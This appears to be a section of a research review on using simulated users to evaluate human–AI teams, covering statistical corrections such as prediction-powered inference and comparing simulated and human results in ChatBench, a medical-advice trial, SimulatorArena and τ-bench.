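Zhou and colleagues, who ran the τ-bench study, recommend that benchmark builders compare agents broadly with simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easier and harder ones. For τ-bench, people would need to try airline tasks as well as shop tasks, because otherwise the builder would not know whether the simulated airline passengers were realistic.

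They also want builders to improve a simulator using one set of human conversations and test it on another. A simulator adjusted until it matches 50 clerks will probably match those 50 better than the next 50. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues did not train any simulator on the human conversations they used as their reference.

Their third recommendation is to report simulated behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately. For example, simulated customers might explain their problem more fully than real ones but give up sooner. These two errors could cancel out, so that the agent's success rate looks right even though the conversations are unlike real ones.

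Finally, builders should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same when people replace the simulated collaborators. The size of the human subset limits which differences this check can detect. If two agents each succeed in about 60% of 100 human sessions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points. A subset of that size could confirm a simulated lead of 25 points, but a lead of 4 points could remain or disappear by chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,150 human sessions per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempted the same tasks. When agents score close together, builders will often have to report that they can't tell from the human sessions which one is better.

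### Correcting the simulated score

People's results can also correct the simulated score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. In a team evaluation, the prediction for a task is the result with a simulated partner, f, and the trusted measurement is the result with a person, Y. Both are 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate of the human team score is

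estimate = mean of f over N simulated tasks + mean of (Y − f) over n paired tasks

A paired task is one that both a person and the simulator attempt. The second term measures the simulator's average error, which the formula uses to correct the result from the large simulated sample.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,100 tasks at random from a large archive.

1. The simulator attempts 1,000 of them with the assistant, and the teams succeed on 75%.
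2. People attempt the other 100 with the same assistant, and 60% of those teams succeed.
3. The simulator attempts the same 100 tasks, and 72% of its teams succeed.
4. The average difference between people and simulator is 0.60 − 0.72 = −0.12.
5. The corrected estimate is 0.75 − 0.12 = 0.63.

The correction can change the conclusion of a team evaluation. If the AI alone succeeds on 71% of tasks, the uncorrected score of 75% suggests complementarity, but the corrected score suggests that the person and the AI do worse together than the AI does alone.

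Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples, a 95% confidence interval built with this method contains the true value about 95% of the time, however inaccurate the simulator is. But the basic version requires the evaluator to draw both sets of tasks at random from the same source, and to finalize the simulator without using the human results that will correct it.

To select tasks at random and still cover every domain and difficulty, an evaluator can divide the tasks into groups, draw at random within each group, and weight each group's result by its share of all tasks. If 70% of the archive is retail tasks and 30% is airline tasks, people can do 50 of each, as long as the retail result counts for 70% of the estimate.

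### When the simulator reduces precision

The corrected estimate can be less precise than the human results on their own. Its variance, which measures how much it would change from one sample to another, is about

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With people alone the variance is Var(Y)/n. The first term of the formula is small when there are many simulated tasks, so the result depends mostly on whether Y − f varies less than Y does. That in turn depends on the correlation between human and simulated results, ρ:

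Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ√(Var(Y) × Var(f))

In the example, Var(Y) is 0.24 and Var(f) is about 0.20. If ρ is 0.7, Var(Y − f) is about 0.133 and the variance of the estimate is about 0.00153. Without the simulator, the evaluator would need 0.24/0.00153, or about 157, human sessions to get the same precision, instead of 100. If ρ is only 0.2, Var(Y − f) rises to about 0.352, and the estimate is only as precise as one from about 64 human sessions alone, so the evaluator would do better to use the 100 human sessions without the simulator.

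For example, in both columns below, people succeed on 60 of the 100 paired tasks and the simulator succeeds on 72, so the correction is −0.12 either way.

| Result on the 100 paired tasks | ρ about 0.7 | ρ about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 59 | 48 |
| Only the simulator's team succeeds | 13 | 24 |
| Only the human's team succeeds | 1 | 12 |
| Both fail | 27 | 16 |

In the first column, the simulator and the people disagree on 14 tasks, nearly always in the same direction. In the second, they disagree on 36 tasks, in both directions. The correction then contains the simulator's noise as well as the people's, so another sample of 100 could easily give quite a different correction.

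Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid this loss by giving the simulator an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = mean of Y over n tasks + λ × (mean of f over N tasks − mean of f over n tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human results. The simulator scored 0.72 on the 100 paired tasks and 0.75 on the other 1,000, which suggests that the people happened to get slightly harder tasks. The original method therefore raises the human score by the full 3 points, from 0.60 to 0.63. This adjustment makes sense only if tasks that are hard for the simulator are also hard for people.

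The best weight for an average is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

where Cov(Y, f) is the covariance, a measure of how closely the two results rise and fall together. The evaluator estimates it from the paired tasks. These are the results for the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error | Worth in human sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human sessions alone | 0.60 | ±0.096 | 100 |
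| Full weight, ρ = 0.7 | 0.63 | ±0.077 | 157 |
| Full weight, ρ = 0.2 | 0.63 | ±0.120 | 64 |
| Tuned weight (0.70), ρ = 0.7 | 0.62 | ±0.072 | 180 |
| Tuned weight (0.20), ρ = 0.2 | 0.61 | ±0.094 | 104 |

With these variances, giving the simulator full weight improves precision only if the correlation is above about 0.50. At a correlation of 0.2, full weight reduces precision, while tuning the weight improves it very slightly. Tuning also protects the conclusion about complementarity. The human sessions alone show that the team does worse than the AI's 71%, but adding the weakly correlated simulator at full weight widens the interval until it includes 71%. Tuning is guaranteed not to reduce precision only in large samples, so an evaluator with only a few dozen human sessions could still lose a little precision by estimating the weight badly.

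### How much a simulator can add

With the tuned weight, n human sessions are worth

n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

Adding more simulated tasks soon makes little difference. At a correlation of 0.7, 100 human sessions are worth 180 when combined with 1,000 simulated tasks and 194 with 10,000, and they can't be worth more than 196 however many simulated tasks are added. For 100 sessions to be worth 500, the correlation would have to be about 0.9.

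Such correlations may be impossible to reach on many tasks because people differ so much from one another. In *SimulatorArena*, paired people disagreed 35.3% of the time. At that rate, one person's result could correlate with another's at no more than about 0.29. A simulator that behaved exactly like one more person, and attempted each task once, would make 100 human sessions as informative as at most about 109.

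Running the simulator many times on each task and averaging the results would help, because the average reflects the task's difficulty more than the luck of one attempt. If those averages matched people's success rates perfectly, 100 human sessions would be as informative as up to about 142 without the simulator. Improving on that would require giving the simulator information about the individual, such as their skill. These figures are rough, since they rest on only 34 pairs, but they show that even a perfectly realistic simulator may save few human sessions.

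Whether simulation is worth the money also depends on prices. The example's 1,100 simulated sessions would cost up to about $360 at *SimulatorArena*'s prices. They replace 80 human sessions, worth $880, at a correlation of 0.7, but only four, worth $44, at 0.2. In the second case, the evaluator should recruit four more people instead. If the human sessions needed experts at $400 each, replacing even four would justify the simulation. A developer may also want the simulated sessions to look for faults, even if they save no money.

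The method has saved a good deal of human work in the natural sciences. In the *Science* version of their paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues tested whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure. They needed 316 expert-labelled examples with AlphaFold's predictions and 799 without them. For a question about gene activity, the reduction was smaller, from 900 examples to 764. Those predictions concern molecules, whose properties may be easier to predict than a person's next decision.

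### Results with simulated survey respondents

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried these corrections on simulated people. They used a national survey of what Americans eat and two opinion questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. Four small language models from 2024 generated answers for the participants. For each survey or question, the researchers corrected the estimate with 100 people's real answers, then checked it against everyone's answers.

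The results below are averages over the three questions. Error is the distance from the true average, as a percentage of it.

| How the model generated answers | Error without correction | Error with tuned weight | Change in value of human sample, full weight | Change in value of human sample, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.0% |
| From a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
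| After fine-tuning on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| After fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.3% |

With the simulated answers at full weight, 100 human answers were worth only 57 to 68. With the weight tuned, they were worth 101 to 107, and 114 in the best single case, which was the persona method on the diet survey. A gain of 14% implies a correlation of only about 0.35 by the formula above.

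The large fall in error came mostly from the 100 people's answers, and the simulator made their average slightly more precise. The tuned weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates stayed close to what the people had said. Larger models might do better. The study also concerns single survey answers, and a session with an AI assistant could be easier or harder to predict.

A simulator's value can also be expressed as a number of people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to choose how many simulated answers an analyst can safely use. If the simulator differs greatly from people, the analyst should use few answers and accept a wide interval. For yes-or-no questions, the chosen number also shows how many real respondents the model can replace. This number describes the simulated answers alone, whereas the gains in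 the table come from combining them with human answers.

A team can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator, but it can't then use the same answers to correct it. Krsteski and colleagues split 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between the two uses, and the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning made the estimates more efficient on average, but also more biased and less predictable. A team with few human sessions should therefore use most of them to check and correct the simulator, at least if the simulator is meant to estimate a score.

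### Whom and what the sample has to represent

The correction applies to the people and systems whose data produced it. Krsteski and colleagues found that a correction for the whole population can make the estimate for one group worse. After they corrected the fine-tuned models' estimates on the diet survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. An overall correction in an evaluation of an AI assistant could likewise improve the average estimate while making the estimate for inexperienced clerks worse. A developer who wants to make a claim about inexperienced clerks needs enough of them in the human sample to check it.

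Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish two ways a simulated panel can go wrong. It may represent the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for people of a given kind. An evaluator can fix the mix by giving some groups more weight, if the panel contains enough of each. Weighting doesn't correct wrong answers, which only answers from real people can reveal.

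The human sample may have the wrong mix of people too. If experienced clerks are overrepresented and the evaluator knows everyone's experience, weighting can correct for it, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to such cases. Differences that nobody has recorded are much harder to correct for. If clerks who work well with AI are more likely to volunteer, the sample will overstate the team score, and the correction will carry that error into the simulated results. Tigre and Souto simulated this kind of problem, with people's willingness to answer depending on the answer they would have given. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

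A correction measured with one assistant may be wrong for the next, so the systems matter as much as the people. A common way to make a simulator controllable is to label recorded conversations after they have ended and fine-tune the model on the labels. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that this produces a biased simulator, and that its scores can become wildly unstable when the agent behaves differently from the one in the recordings. They also report that simulators built to avoid the bias worked well with unfamiliar agents, so better design may reduce the problem.

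Zhou and colleagues ask for a new comparison with people in each setting. They warn that their own results may not hold for coding or medical work, because their human participants were US residents playing a customer's role with a single agent. Tigre and Souto likewise treat any check as valid only for a particular kind of question, population, model version, prompt and time.

A developer with eighteen assistants would thus need to test each one with people to make claims about them all, which takes 1,800 sessions at 100 per assistant. If the developer simulates all eighteen and recruits people only for the three that do best in simulation, the number of human sessions falls to 300. The developer can then say how well people work with those three, but not that they are the best of the eighteen, since an assistant rejected after simulation may have been one that people would have used better.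 Testing one or two of the rejected assistants with people would give some idea of how likely that is.

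## Do simulated partners predict how well real teams score?

Simulated sessions can replace some human ones only if the scores of simulated and real teams rise and fall together. Researchers have tested this on exam questions, medical decisions, mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators given only a prompt produced team scores that were too high on the exam questions and medical decisions, and in the medical study those scores barely correlated with the real ones. Simulators that drew on records of people doing the same task matched human results more closely, but they were tested only with assistants that those people had already worked with.

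### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench*, by Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each right answer. The page blocked copying and pasting, so people had to type the question. Some tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, while others used the chatbot from the start.

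Benchmarks often require a model to reply with a single letter. Scores in this format differed from the team scores by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer freely, as they would in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the original gap came from the test format. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by models answering freely and by people who went straight to the chatbot.

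| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral reasoning | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o scores higher than Llama in all five subjects, alone and with people. But its average lead shrinks from 25 points alone to 9 with people, and to 5 with people who tried the questions first. A buyer who relied on the solo scores would pick the better model but greatly overestimate its advantage for users.

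Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning the user repeated the question almost exactly, the model answered and the user submitted that answer. Some teams gave wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o got right every time when it worked alone. In those teams' conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time, and it often failed because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number. Users also reached the right answer on some questions that the model nearly always got wrong alone, especially when the model was Llama.

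### What fine-tuning added

Chang and colleagues then built a simulator from GPT-4o. It receives the exam question, writes an opening message, and after each reply either continues the conversation or submits an answer. They fine-tuned it on people's conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it by having it produce conversations about the other 159 from the beginning. They compared it with the same simulator without fine-tuning and with an earlier role-played simulator called IQA-EVAL.

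Simulated and real team accuracy were compared question by question, using correlation and mean absolute error. The correlation is high if the questions that are hard for people are also hard for the simulator, but it doesn't change if every simulated score is ten points too high. The mean absolute error includes such a shift because it is the average distance between the two scores.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error in points, GPT-4o | Error in points, Llama |
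|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 | 22 |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 | 23 |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 | 17 |

For teams using Llama, the two role-played simulators, which used no human data, predicted people's results less well than Llama's solo score did. Fine-tuning on human data raised the correlation with people's results by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama. For Llama, the fine-tuned simulator's correlation was still only 0.04 higher than the solo score's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 124 usable questions.

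Before fine-tuning, the simulator's main fault was that it did not make the mistakes people make, so far too many questions received a perfect team score. These scoring errors mostly raise the score, so averaging over more questions would not cancel them out, and the published team score would be inflated.

Some of the remaining error of 15 to 17 points is noise in the human scores, since some questions had only five human answers. If eight people answer a question on which the true team accuracy is 75%, their score will miss that figure by about 12 points on average. The fine-tuned simulator may therefore be more accurate than the table suggests. However, it was trained on conversations with both chatbots, so the test shows that it can handle new questions, but not how well it would do with a new assistant.

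### Patients and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. The choices ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient should consider. Participants played the patient, chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home.

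The researchers also ran the trial with GPT-4o in the patient's role. They prompted it with the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and asked it to write short messages in everyday language. GPT-4o had ten conversations for each scenario with each of the three models, 300 in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
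| Simulated patients with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The control group, who mostly used search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's, chose the right response about as often as people with a chatbot. Their odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high as those of chatbot users, which puts their success rate below one half. A developer who compared that rate with the simulated patients' 60.7% would have concluded that the chatbots helped people identify conditions, the opposite of the result with real people.

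Bean and colleagues also tested whether people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. For the choice of response, regressing people's accuracy on simulated patients' accuracy gave slopes of 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means people's accuracy was about 33 percentage points higher on a scenario that simulated patients always got right than on one that simulated patients always got wrong.

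The slope of 0.33 is lower than it should be, but a low slope does not necessarily mean a low correlation. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose correctly either all ten times or never, whereas people's scores were less extreme. If human scores varied half as much as simulated ones, a slope of 0.33 would correspond to a correlation of 0.66. The simulations may therefore have partly distinguished hard decisions from easy ones, even though they got the success rates badly wrong.

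For naming conditions, however, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict people's scores. These estimates are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the margins of error are as wide as ±0.51.

### What people told the models and what they took from the replies

The trial's transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. Around half of the participants who saw a relevant condition left it out of their final answer.

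The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

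Small omissions could matter a great deal. Two people given the same brain haemorrhage scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

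A language model playing the patient probably has an advantage at both points. Its prompt contains the whole scenario, and telling it to have no medical knowledge does not remove what it learned in training about which symptoms matter. The human participants were also acting. They were not in pain or frightened, and real patients might describe their symptoms better or worse than the participants did.

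### Ratings of tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena* reports more favourable results, based mainly on ratings of assistants rather than task success. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work with nine assistants and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then did the same kinds of task with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each pairing of an assistant with one of three difficulty levels (for mathematics) or three document types (for writing). They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the human and simulated averages.

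A prompt that simply asked GPT-4o to think through the conversation and then act as the user gave a correlation of 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. The researchers then added a profile of the particular person, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's real conversation. The profile described what the person knew or wanted and how they behaved, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. For a mathematics problem, it could grade the student's grasp of each concept on a four-step scale from "knows well" to "not introduced". The best profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 in tutoring and 0.70 in writing.

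The simulated students' messages also became more like those of real students, who wrote about 16 words at a time. Simulated students wrote 88 words with the simplest prompt and 24 with the best profile. In tutoring, it did not help to add more than a description of how the student interacted. Writing tasks needed the full profile, presumably because the user contributes more of the content.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rater, GPT-4o. When it rated the real human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. The tutoring simulator's correlation of 0.77 is therefore close to the highest we could expect with this rater, while the writing simulator's is further below 0.89.

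A correlation across 27 groups can also overstate how well a simulator ranks assistants. On writing tasks, people gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two small Phi-3 models from Microsoft, which account for six of the 27 groups. If people rated those six lowest, a simulator that did the same and ordered the other 21 at random would still reach a correlation of about 0.52 on average. The simulator without a profile reached 0.55, so it may have done little more than separate the two weak models from the rest.

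The profiles raise a different problem because each comes from the same conversation whose rating it helps predict. If a bad tutor makes a student impatient, the profile may describe an impatient student, and a simulation based on it will be hard on that tutor again. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues produced their permanently dissatisfied users this way, by turning dissatisfaction with the original agent into a lasting trait. A similar effect could explain part of the rise from 0.61 to 0.77. A fairer test would use a profile from a person's session with one assistant to predict their rating of another.

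### Human data from the same task

Whether the simulators had learned from human data explains much of the difference between the medical trial and the other two studies. The simulated patients had only a prompt, as did the untrained simulators in *ChatBench*, and both made their teams more successful than real ones. Agreement with real teams improved in both studies that added data from people doing the same task. The tasks, assistants and measures stayed the same, so the human data is the most likely reason.

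The scores of 0.77 for profiles and 0.65 for fine-tuning don't show that profiles work better. The profile score compares averages of about 17 conversations each, while the fine-tuning score compares single questions with a handful of human answers, so chance lowers it more. Human data also doesn't fully explain how well simulators predict scores. A prompted simulator reached 0.61 in tutoring without any, perhaps because it is easier to predict that people will dislike a weak tutor than to predict which illness they will fail to name.

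Bean and colleagues have published their medical transcripts, so researchers could test the explanation by fine-tuning a simulated patient on seven of the scenarios and measuring how well it predicts people's scores on the other three. If it still predicted poorly, the task would be part of the problem as well as the prompt.

Human data from other tasks may help as well, at least with ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) first tested its simulators on WildChat, a collection of people's ordinary chatbot conversations, and then had them rate the recorded *SimulatorArena* conversations turn by turn. At every model size, their average ratings matched people's better than those of prompted models did. But rating a conversation that real people have already held is easier than taking part in one.

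### Correct rankings with wrong scores

Comparisons are more accurate when errors common to both sides cancel out. Zerhoudi (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Wrong Together*, using survey answers from 12 countries and six language models. The models' average estimate of the share of people in a country who would choose an answer was off by 19.9 points on average. Their estimates of the difference between two countries were off by 16.6 points.

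The improvement was modest. About two-thirds of the error the models shared was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when two countries were compared. But each country also had errors of its own, and the difference between two countries includes the errors specific to each. Simulated comparisons of assistants are therefore probably only somewhat more reliable than simulated scores.

Zerhoudi also estimated the constant error from people's answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 points to 12.9. Researchers evaluating teams could similarly use results from real people to measure a simulator's error on several assistants, then subtract that error from the simulated score of a new assistant. Checking whether several simulators agree would not replace this measurement, because simulators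 with the same bias can agree and still be wrong.

However, a single correction would not suit every task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users in customer-service tests made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Subtracting the average error would leave the scores for both groups of tasks wrong. It could also distort comparisons between agents that succeed on different tasks.

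### Newer models

The human results in *ChatBench*, the medical trial and *SimulatorArena* all come from people using models released in 2024 or earlier. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people would benefit or the gap between the models' solo scores and team scores would grow.

Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test newer assistants. Simulated students reached the right answer 90% of the time with GPT-5 but only 48% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 76% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model. Gemini may have scored low because the researchers limited the newer models' reasoning before each reply, or because the simulated students handled its style of tutoring badly. None of the human participants had used Gemini, so the study can't separate these explanations.

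The practice has continued with the models of 2026. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tested 20 assistants with simulated users on tasks that include *SimulatorArena*'s tutoring problems. In mathematics, scores ranged from 80.7 for MiniMax M3 to 98.7 for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark grades the solution that the tutor gives or endorses, regardless of what the student makes of it, so these scores don't measure how well the team did. Deng and colleagues checked only whether the simulated users kept to their assigned character and the facts of the task, which the simulated patients in the medical trial might also have done.

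Zhou, Hsu and colleagues came closest to a recent replication when they compared six simulators using 351 sessions in which people had agents build things such as web apps and games. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking closest to the reference, so it may be useful for ranking beyond tutoring and writing. The measures that *SimulatorArena* uses to judge simulators did less well, detecting only six of ten deliberate faults in tests with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user. When the researchers combined the measures into one score, simulated users instructed to approve broken work scored higher than those without that instruction. A developer who chose a simulator by that score could end up with one that approves faulty work.

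## What changed when people replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench

Two groups of researchers have replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with people while keeping the agent and the scoring program the same. In both studies, the agent succeeded less often with people than with simulated customers.

### One task from start to finish

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, give the agent software tools and a company's rules to follow. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One of the retail tasks works like this:

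1. The customer's script says that they have received a keyboard and a smart thermostat. They want to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, they want to exchange only the thermostat.
2. The agent cannot see the script. It has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders, and has to find out who the customer is and what they want.
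3. During the conversation, the customer has to mention the condition about the keyboard. Otherwise the agent may order a clicky keyboard without a backlight.
4. Afterwards, a program compares the shop's database with the single final state that the task's designers expect. It also searches the agent's messages for any information that the customer was supposed to receive. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 if anything is wrong.

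Customers cannot change the shop's records themselves, so τ-bench has no score for a human working alone. It measures how well an agent works with a customer, but not whether the two achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either would alone.

### Success with people and with simulators

To study the sim-to-real gap, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults to play the customers in all 165 tasks. The agent, which was GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of the 495 conversations with people. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general assistant models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time.

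The success rate with human customers has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 14-point difference, although luck probably raised the highest of the 31 results somewhat. With each of four models fine-tuned to imitate users or play characters, the success rate was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated scripts, not to greater realism.

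The researchers also kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the script and answered the survey responsibly. Real customers can be careless, so the gap might be wider without this filter.

Seshadri and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They used GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

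| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The two versions of Claude differ by almost 9 points. The newer one may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training. In either case, a developer can't compare two published scores if the agents faced different simulated customers.

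About 220 people in the United States then each attempted four retail tasks from a set of 18, and the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because the researchers chose the 18 tasks to cover all levels of difficulty equally. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent succeeded on 50.0% of the same 18 tasks, so the average gap was only about 5 points.

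Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated customers would rank agents correctly.

### How people behaved as customers

Zhou and colleagues compared what the customers wrote by counting words and phrases in each turn.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
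| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also gave more information at once. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people wrote 32% of theirs. UserLM-8B, a fine-tuned simulator, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in two polite sentences. The agent at first failed to identify the person, and that conversation took eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. But one pair of conversations can't show that the wording caused the failure, since the agent might have made the same mistake with GPT-4o in another run.

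When the agent made mistakes, simulated customers were less likely than people to complain and more likely to suggest something else. In an airline task where the agent kept finding the wrong booking, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, apologised and asked for help. But people rarely showed open frustration either. On the 50-task subset, both people and GPT-5 mini used emotional words in 1.3% of their turns.

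Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. But turns were similar in average length, at 13.4 words for GPT-4o and 11 to 15 for the different groups of people. Simulated customers may therefore differ from people more in how much their messages vary than in their average length.

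Zhou and colleagues argue that polite, well-informed customers put the agent in an "easy mode" and so raise its success rate. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one behaviour at a time. Seshadri and colleagues came closer to doing so when they told GPT-4o to use polite words only once or twice in a conversation. The success rate on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, nearer to the human figure, but that is only three fewer successes in 90 conversations and could easily be chance.

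### Opposite errors and the average

A small difference in average success can hide large errors on particular kinds of task. Suppose an evaluator has equal numbers of hard and easy tasks:

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

The two average success rates are equal, although the simulator is wrong by 20 points on every kind of task. An evaluator who used it to decide which tasks an agent can handle would be badly misled.

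Both studies therefore report a calibration error, which averages the size of the errors without letting them cancel. They sort the tasks into groups, or bins, by difficulty. Then

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people in bin i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the bin's share of the total. In the example this is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. The difference between the overall averages can never be larger than the calibration error, but it can be much smaller.

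Seshadri and colleagues found a calibration error of 15.1 points for participants in the United States, about three times the difference between the averages. The error varied by dialect and country.

### The hardest tasks

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers make an agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, but this result depends partly on how they measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer, sorted the tasks into six bins by success rate, from 0% to 100%, and picked three tasks from each bin. With people as customers, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time in the 0% bin and 39.0% of the time in the 60% bin.

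The result for the 0% bin is weaker evidence than it looks. Success there could not fall below zero, so people could only match the simulated result or exceed it. The tasks were also in that bin partly through bad luck, since an agent that completes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵). If the researchers had run the simulator again on the same tasks, the agent would probably have completed some of them.

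As a rough estimate, if the tasks' long-run success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five runs would have an expected long-run rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Bin | Expected success in new simulated runs | Success with people | Error using the original runs | Error using the expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 30.8% | 31 points too low | 17 points too low |
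| 60% | 57% | 39.0% | 21 points too high | 18 points too high |

On this assumption, almost half the apparent underestimate on the hardest tasks disappears, while most of the overestimate on the moderate ones remains. The true figure for the 0% bin could be higher or lower than 14%, and would be close to zero if GPT-4o, playing the customer, could never complete those tasks. Even then, the finding would rest on only three tasks.

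The same problem inflates the calibration error. If success rates were evenly spread, a simulator that succeeded exactly as often as people on every task would still show an error of about 9 points. The reported error of 15.1 points is therefore less serious than it would be if a perfect simulator scored zero.

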